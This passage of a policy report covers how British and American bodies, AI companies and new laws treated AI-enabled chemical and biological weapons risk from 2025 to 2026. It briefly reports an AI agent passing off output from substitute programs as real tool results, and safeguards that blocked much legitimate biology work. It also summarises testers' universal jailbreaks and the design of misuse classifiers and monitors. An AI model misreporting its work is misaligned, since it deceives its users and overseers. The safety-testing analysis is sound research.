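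The institute's remit also narrowed. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release that accompanied the speech, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP chairing the Commons science committee, that other parts of his department were dealing with those matters.

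The partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research arm, is harder to count as a change. In his Munich speech, Kyle said that the institute "will collaborate" with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific abilities of advanced models, those useful for both legitimate research and making weapons. In his letter ten days later he used the present tense, as though the two teams already worked together. They probably did, and the speech made an existing arrangement sound new.

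Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both men had reasons to play down the change, and Hogarth's account is slightly oversimplified. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had also worked on the manipulation of public opinion and on biased systems in transport and the emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these topics.

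Even there, the institute gave up less than the announcement suggested. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, lists a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants among the year's achievements.

Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". This was a fair reading of the press release, which does not mention loss of control, but in Munich Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and something to avoid at all costs. Britain kept both weapons and loss of control on its agenda after the Paris organisers had dropped them from the summit programme, but moved them from the heading of "safety" to "security".

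The speech, the press release and the letter all listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks. Ministers evidently wanted the public to associate the institute with these weapons.

### AISI's tests before and after Paris

A recruitment advert from when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute describes a Chem/Bio team that studied whether models could give detailed laboratory instructions, help with failed experiments, or design new or modified biological agents. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models* advertised a post in the Chem-Bio work stream, covering much the same subjects.

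The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the government published on 18 December 2025, is the best public evidence of what the team found. It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 models. The table shows when a model first reached the standard in each of four kinds of test.

| Test | Standard to reach | First model to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts' score of 38% | Early 2024 |
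| Advice on failed experiments | Experts' scores of 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Written laboratory protocols | 5 out of 10 for feasibility | Late 2024 |
| Advice based on photographs of laboratory work | Experts' scores of 42% to 64%, depending on the task | Mid-2025 |

Models passed three of these four standards before the Paris summit opened. So British officials already had worrying results on biology when they read the draft statement, but it is not known whether those results influenced the decision not to sign.

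AISI wrote more than 280 questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or comparable experience answered fewer than half of them correctly. By 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than these experts in biology. If that margin is relative to the experts' 38%, the model answered roughly six in ten questions correctly.

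Answering questions is also a long way from making anything. AISI came closer to measuring uplift by asking people without specialist training to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Some had a leading AI model and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% of the group with the model did.

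The published evidence on o1 before Paris lacked this comparison, and even the low end of the interval is a large effect. But the comparison still concerns only a written plan. AISI reported that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But it did not publish figures or say how a group without the model performed. The people who consulted the model more may also have been more careful or persistent, which could explain their success.

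The models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

AISI also tested the safeguards that companies use to stop their models answering dangerous questions. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they tested. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to get one model to answer biological misuse requests, but more than seven hours and a new method of their own for a model released six months later. Beaumont says joint biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses.

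That progress was mostly in closed models. Ten months after the summit, which had promoted open models, AISI reported that users can easily remove an open model's training to refuse harmful requests and switch off any separate monitoring.

AISI's work on these weapons is a fairly clear case of continuity, since the team, the methods and several of the main findings all predate February 2025. Its testers compare models with "labs' own risk thresholds", and AISI did not take over the work on shared thresholds, the main task that the summits had dropped.

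### British money and staff

In October 2025, eight months after the Munich speech, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published its research budgets to 2030. AISI had £66 million for 2025/26 and would get £60 million in each of the next four years to "maintain current operations". This is a cut of about 9% before inflation, although ministers had described the institute's subjects as among the gravest facing the country. The department gave a single figure for the whole institute, so the share for chemistry and biology is unknown.

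By August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was recruiting for its chemical and biological team. In its job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* (2026), the institute promised that the team would "hugely scale" its tests and research over the next twelve months. The team by then included virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and software engineers, and the new recruit would study specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. Bengio's report had warned about such tools before the Paris summit, but AISI's published results had mainly covered general chatbots.

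In October 2026, the British government promised an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the Treasury spreads this over the same four years, the planned budget will rise by half. The article connects the decision mainly to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models and to fears of cyberattacks, so the increase cannot all be treated as a response to biological risk.

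Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a separate £165 million in that month's Budget for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which was explicitly about biology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million of public money will go to a new independent non-profit laboratory. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026) reports that the government also announced 65 million to develop countermeasures to pathogens, which accounts for the rest of the initiative.

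The laboratory is the first new British institution in this field since Paris, but its main job differs from AISI's. Its researchers will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. That work would help against a natural epidemic as much as an attack, and it doesn't involve deciding whether a chatbot is too dangerous to release. The government's announcement covers only biological threats, although Kyle had mentioned chemical weapons alongside them in Munich.

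### The American institute under a new name

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and three weeks before the Paris summit. This ended a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report the results of their safety tests to the government. CBRN weapons had been a leading concern of the order, whose first example of a dangerous capability was making it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use them.

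The US AI Safety Institute, which outlasted the order by a few months, had also been working on the subject before Paris. Late in 2024 it asked for public advice on the safety of AI models built for chemistry and biology, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) is dated 3 December. MacCarthy (2025) recalls in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that the American and British institutes also published joint assessments of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around that time.

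On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for far too long. CAISI's remit still included chemical and biological weapons. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

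The word "demonstrable" suited this administration. Testers can measure whether a model helps someone plan a synthesis, but a future loss of control, which the statement does not mention, is much harder to demonstrate. Lutnick's department had separated the two risks by the strength of the evidence for each.

CAISI was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty is awkward for a body that measures risk, and it makes CAISI unlikely to sponsor shared international thresholds.

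Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, thought the emphasis had shifted from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because CAISI was to hold AI systems to national security standards without letting those standards limit innovators. MacKenzie is right about the list of subjects, but it does little to make up for the fact that companies that declined to cooperate no longer faced a reporting duty.

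### The Action Plan and what followed

The administration wrote more about these weapons in July 2025, in a national strategy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Its biosecurity section warns that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. The main remedy is to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and to enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary assurances.

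Screening works at a later stage than a chatbot's refusal. Someone who has a design, from whatever source, still needs the physical material, and a supplier can stop the order. The measure therefore offers some protection even against open models, which the same plan encouraged. But the rule applies to federally funded institutions, so it doesn't reach a private buyer who deals with a careless supplier.

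The plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in CBRN weapons and explosives. Five months after its vice-president dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, the US government was asking for tests that officials at Bletchley would have recognised.

A year later the White House issued a policy on high-risk research in the life sciences. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap, but the policy does not stop federal funding for biological research that uses AI. Monitoring can be useful, particularly when capabilities change every few months, but it does not commit anyone to act on the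 group's findings.

There is good evidence that the American government remained concerned about these weapons, but little evidence that it kept testing at the same pace or in the same depth. Lutnick's statement gave CAISI a long list of duties but no budget, staff numbers or timetable for publishing results. Britain has a published budget for its institute and two years of results in chemistry and biology.

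### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces the main passages.

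The accord has four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

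All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. Unlike the Seoul text, the accord refers to chemical threats and biosecurity, but its four layers do not require companies to set thresholds or hold back a dangerous model. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company's biological monitoring worked perfectly, the company could still decide for itself how much danger to accept.

The accord adds outside checking, which was the weakest part of the earlier promises. An auditor working with a company should see more than METR and the Midas Project could in 2025, though much depends on which auditor the company chooses and whether anyone publishes the findings. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law later.

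### "Security" or "safety"

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the most direct case for the new vocabulary. He argued that politicians adopted "AI safety" in 2023 because the term was flexible enough to cover real risks while placating people who feared extinction. The British and American institutes spent their time on the real risks, including non-experts making chemical or biological weapons, but their names made them sound worried about runaway machines. In his view, the British institute's new name gave the public a more accurate impression of its work.

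Events since then mostly support him. An American administration hostile to "safety" kept biosecurity and chemical weapons in CAISI's remit, the Action Plan and the accord. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the institute, and a Labour government renamed it and later increased its funding. An official can justify work on weapons threats to colleagues who would cut anything with "safety" in its title. The vocabulary may not be the only reason the work continued, because models also became much better at biology over the same period, which would have worried a defence ministry whatever the problem was called.

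The objection is that security bodies let fewer people in and tell the public less. The 2026 Chem-Bio post requires Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance for which applicants typically need around ten years' residence in the UK. Kyle said in Munich that the government could not discuss its results on models publicly but would share them with allies. Most of the sixty signatories in Paris would not be among those allies, including some whose citizens would be just as exposed to a pathogen.

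Much of this secrecy predates the renaming, however. The AI Safety Institute had already advertised a Chem-Bio post that required Developed Vetting and was open only to British nationals. Bouverot, the French envoy, had also accepted in 2024 that each country would keep its national security tests to itself. The renaming made the secrecy more explicit, but changing the name back to "safety" would not make the files public.

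Publishing every test result would be unwise, because a list of the exact questions on which a model gives good advice about a toxin would help a poisoner. It is harder to decide how much officials can publish short of that, and the practice of the AI Security Institute (AISI) has varied. *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, describes the institute's cyber work at length, including a suite of more than 80 automated tests. It lists "Dual-use Science" second among the institute's priorities but, according to a footnote, does not cover the details. By its own account, AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

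Seven months later AISI published the scores, the comparison with internet users and the jailbreak times, so it was still fairly open under its new name. But it did not name the models in its comparison of safeguards. Readers learn that experts broke through one leading system's biological safeguards in ten minutes, but not whose system it was, so they cannot press that company to do better. Publishing the name once the company had fixed the fault would reveal little sensitive information.

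Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that, with this narrower focus, the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, and that it was unclear who would now deal with bias. MacCarthy liked the new name but agreed that bias was a real risk and that testing institutes ought to assess it. Neither was talking about weapons, and an institute with a fixed budget may well do better work on biology if it does less of everything else. But civil society groups that work on discrimination then have less reason to follow or defend its work.

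Independence from AI companies may become the more pressing problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits and support to the new British biosecurity laboratory, while AISI tests the same companies' models for biological misuse. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who now works at Anthropic, welcomed the laboratory. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and its work on vaccines benefits from the best available models. But the government will depend on the companies' goodwill for its biological defences, and AISI already relies on their cooperation to test models before release. Kyle had assured companies in Munich that the institute's testing was not "a barrier to market access", so if AISI finds that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, the company still decides first what to do.

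## How company thresholds and new laws took up the risk

When tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer first applies its own safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so within about five months of the Paris summit, and both added safeguards before they knew whether their models were dangerous enough to need them. By the end of 2025, the European Union, California and New York had put parts of this approach into law.

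### The threshold most companies share

Three months after the summit, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published its *Issue Brief* (2025), which compares the biological thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies had some version of the same threshold, which a model crosses when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have.

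Companies prefer capability thresholds because they can test what a model does. A limit on the risk itself, such as a maximum yearly chance of an attack, would be more direct, but nobody can estimate that chance reliably.

The shared wording still leaves a lot to judgement, because every company qualifies the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these words has an agreed measure. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI, like Anthropic, compares its models with the tools of a fixed year, in its case 2021, while Amazon and Meta compare theirs with whatever is available at the time. If the baseline moves forward every year, each new model may add only a little to the last, and a company could go from harmless to dangerous models without ever recording a significant step. A fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as time passes.

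The Forum advised companies to combine several kinds of tests, since no single result is likely to be conclusive. It also treated reaching the threshold as a reason for more assessment or stronger safeguards, not as proof of danger.

This brief comes closest to the shared threshold that ministers had planned in Seoul. But it mostly describes what the companies had already written, and each company kept its own wording. Government experts took part in the discussions behind it, though no government adopted it.

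### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time matched each capability threshold with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 was for models that reached the company's lower CBRN threshold, the one about people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic explained when it released Claude Opus 4 that the policy also required the stronger protections if the company hadn't yet established that a model was far enough below the threshold.

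Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on tasks that stand in for weapons work, including how to acquire a virus. Some outside testers thought it was different in kind from any model they had tried.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) also describes a small uplift trial run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial was limited because one unusually able person can shift the average in groups that small, and because participants only had to write a plan, not carry it out.

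Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude writes and block dangerous material as it appears. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited, borderline and plainly acceptable uses, then generated artificial examples of each. Biosecurity experts had advised that a weapon-maker would get most of the benefit from a long series of exchanges, so the company concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which would let someone keep getting answers, and did not try to block single facts such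 as the chemical formula of sarin.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks and introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a large model would take a long time and the company would have a chance to notice. The controls were mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers.

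The threshold covered all CBRN weapons, but the classifiers at first covered only biological ones, so the older defences would have applied to someone who asked Opus 4 about nerve agents.

### OpenAI's "High" rating in July 2025

According to METR, OpenAI had already described versions of its deep research tool as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out tasks for users, and rated it "High" for biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with this rating.

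Fortune wrote that the rating meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do so and was taking a precaution.

The test results were mixed enough to explain the caution:

- On 350 unpublished questions about failed virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models, although all of them, even the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%.
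- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median scientist with a doctorate, who scored 42%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
- When SecureBio asked it to run a protein design tool, it failed to install the tool, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real results.

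Seven outside experts also each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it could save a graduate student days of research, but that its mistakes might set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI based its decision on the reasoning that its previous models had been close to the threshold, and that several minor improvements could together push a model over it. This is a sensible way to handle a moving comparison, but it makes the exact moment of crossing a matter of opinion.

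The rating led OpenAI to add two layers of automatic monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. These figures don't measure how often the safeguards as a whole fail, because OpenAI had also trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and banned users who kept making them.

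The monitoring was again about biology, although the rating also covered chemistry. OpenAI considered biological threats potentially more severe and used the biological tests as a proxy for the whole category. Both companies gave chemical weapons less specific attention than the names of their thresholds suggest.

OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5 that summer, for the same reason. A year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among nine companies for risk assessment, partly because of its broad tests and use of outside testers. They also wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that had recommended the "High" rating for ChatGPT agent.

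### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels

Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's evaluations, the new version relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. The policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons and focuses more on expert teams than on novices.

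The companion summary *CB Threat Models* says that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under this policy, had probably crossed CB-1. In about a year, the company had gone from being unable to rule out serious help for novices to thinking it likely.

By June 2026, Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treated Claude Opus 5 in July and later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 models.

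By then Anthropic was releasing its most capable model in two forms. Fable, the general version, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November a less capable model answered biology requests that Fable blocked, and life-science organisations could apply for Mythos.

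The safeguards blocked a lot of legitimate science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic told users that its safeguards were just as robust. The number of blocked requests doesn't show how many dangerous ones got through, but the claim may well be true, since a better classifier should both block fewer legitimate requests and miss fewer dangerous ones.

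Anthropic also did not always apply the safeguards its thresholds called for. In August 2026 it disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than the number suggests. Anthropic nevertheless downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

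### What a laboratory trial with novices found

The companies based their ratings mostly on questions, plans and expert opinion. AISI's published comparison of novices also covered only written plans. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that tested actual laboratory work.

Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many participants completed the core of that process.

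In the AI group, four of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The models therefore did not turn novices into competent virologists, which is reassuring about the systems available that summer.

However, very few people in either group finished, so the trial could detect only a very large effect on its main measure. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate to 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the difference more than half the time.

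The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI making people about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them more than two and a half times as likely.

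High scores on written tests did not carry over to the laboratory, which supports the view that the danger is exaggerated. But the four tasks are a reason for worry, and an attacker may have more time, money and persistence than a volunteer. The trial can't settle this disagreement, and it provides little evidence about 2026 models, which Anthropic itself rated as considerably more dangerous. It does show that a company shouldn't treat a model's test scores as a measure of what a beginner can do with it.

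Evidence of real attempts is also limited. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This does not establish that the scientists were building a weapon. They were also trained, while most companies' thresholds are about novices.

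### Three laws that name these weapons

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists CBRN risks as one of four categories of risk that every signatory must consider. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and amendments the following spring made it similar to California's law.

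| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it describes the danger | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon | "the creation or use of" a CBRN weapon, in the bill as first passed |
| Main duties | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, assess risks, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
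| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a dangerous biological model could avoid most of them.

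The European code is stricter. METR quotes the code's requirement that signatories set "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a much more serious threat to a large company than a million-dollar fine.

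Mistral, which had missed the Paris deadline, signed the code, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral the lowest score of the nine companies and urged it to publish a full framework. Mistral may still have complied with the code, which requires signatories to submit their frameworks to the AI Office but lets them keep much of the detail from the public.

### What the laws owe to Seoul

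Company thresholds are older than the Seoul commitments. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published its own before the Bletchley summit. The thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 came from this earlier work, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice to other companies.

The European law's concern with these weapons also predates Seoul. When the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the companies' Seoul commitments, the Act's introductory text already mentioned models that lower the barriers to CBRN weapons. Legislators attributed this concern to "international approaches", so the Bletchley summit may have influenced them. The code's method is closer to Seoul's, since under both, a company writes a framework, sets levels of risk and decides in advance what to do at each. The code's drafters worked after Seoul, when such frameworks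 were already common, and very probably drew on them.

California's definition has a precedent in SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that could help create CBRN weapons that cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it that September. In SB 53, Wiener kept the concern about weapons but relied mainly on transparency. The law requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, which is very close to what companies had promised in Seoul, so California in effect made a voluntary international promise enforceable. New York borrowed much of California's wording, so the Seoul promises influenced its law indirectly.

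The laws cover the companies' frameworks, one of the tasks left for the Paris summit, and add penalties. They do not set shared thresholds, which were also left for Paris. In Europe and in both American states, each company still defines its own.

### Companies that set and revise their own limits

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 on how much they commit companies to do. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

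SaferAI had developed the ideal framework behind the scoring criteria, and a group with other priorities might have weighted them differently. The researchers also graded written commitments, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. But the standard was not impossibly high, since the 54% figure is based entirely on promises that at least one company had already made.

Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. Several also judged their risks relative to competitors. If one company releases a model that gives some help with a pathogen, a second can say that its equally helpful model adds nothing new, and a third can say the same about a slightly more helpful one. Each decision may look reasonable, but together they increase the help available to everyone.

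Some companies had also weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. Stelling and colleagues argued that outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes its changes and its reasons. California's law now requires large developers to publish both when they make an important change. But the law doesn't prevent the change, and the fine is for breaking the framework in force at the time, so a company that expects to exceed its own limit can avoid a violation by changing the limit first.

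Anthropic's CB-2 level shows how hard such a change is to judge. The older wording covered substantial help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks company terms, says the new wording requires a model that can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. That sounds like a higher bar. Anthropic described the revision as a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold".

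The new wording was in place by late May 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its difficult decision that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. The company may have changed the definition to suit the model, or it may have made the threshold more precise because precise thresholds are easier to test and companies learn what matters only as models approach them. Anthropic wrote the definition, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders have few ways to check which explanation is right.

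The larger retreat was from the Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks a company couldn't reduce enough. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. They argue that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead. This argument has some force for the long-term race between companies, but it is weaker for biological misuse, because a model that gives an attacker new help is just as harmful whether or not its developer has rivals.

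Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants governments to take some of these decisions away from companies. In December 2026 he called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent tests and let regulators block a model's release or even its training, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. His five proposed principles don't include a common threshold for biological uplift, so regulators would first have to decide how much uplift to allow.

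## Whether later summits and international forums restored the subject

After Paris, governments had several chances to agree on how much biological help from an AI model is too much. G7 leaders issued a statement on AI in June 2025, and India hosted the next AI summit in February 2026. Neither the G7 statement nor the summit text mentions chemical or biological weapons. In autumn 2026 the American treasury secretary raised biological weapons as a possible subject for talks with China, but the two governments' public statements were mostly about cyberattacks, runaway AI agents and military decisions.

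### The G7's statement on prosperity

In 2023 the G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test their models for biological threats, among other precautions. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) contrasts that code with the G7 leaders' June 2025 statement, pointing out that the statement leaves out AI-powered biological threats and never uses the word "safety".

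The G7's Statement on AI for Prosperity (2025) promised to speed up the use of AI in government and small businesses, meet AI's demand for energy, and help poorer countries gain access to the technology. The leaders were concerned about strained power grids, job security in the cultural industries, and developing countries being shut out of a technological revolution, but they mentioned national security only as something that AI should promote.

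The omission is weaker evidence than the one in Paris, because a statement on prosperity is not an obvious place to mention pathogens. The Paris signatories left the weapons out of a paragraph headed "Trust and Safety". The G7 leaders also kept the Hiroshima code, including its request to test for biological threats, and planned to promote the OECD's reporting scheme for it. However, they now valued the code mostly as a way to persuade small firms to trust AI.

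Kraus treats the statement as part of a wider turn from risk to opportunity, and cites the renaming of the British and American safety institutes as further evidence. The new names can mislead on weapons, because both institutes continued to cover them after dropping "safety" from their titles. His comparison of the two G7 texts is more useful, because it shows that the same governments addressed biological testing in 2023 but did not mention it in 2025.

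### New Delhi's seven pillars

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The structure resembled that of Paris, with safety again inside one part of a broad programme. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by IAPS, a think tank that studies advanced AI, describes panels on how to encourage adoption in finance, healthcare and agriculture.

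Before the AI Impact Summit (2026), the organisers called their theme for trust "Safe & Trusted AI", but the summit's declaration used the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". Under it, governments agreed that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better, without specifying any of them. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, tests and good practice. The commons could in principle include a test for biological misuse, but governments would be least willing to publish the most informative tests.

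The New Delhi declaration is even less specific about danger than the Paris statement. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or thresholds, and it never uses the words "risk" or "safety", though it uses "voluntary" ten times. The Paris signatories had commended Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' promises, while the New Delhi declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives".

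As in Paris, the omission came before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials sent to national delegations on 10 February, already has the same paragraphs on security. The cover note calls the draft revised, so there was an earlier version, which may have differed.

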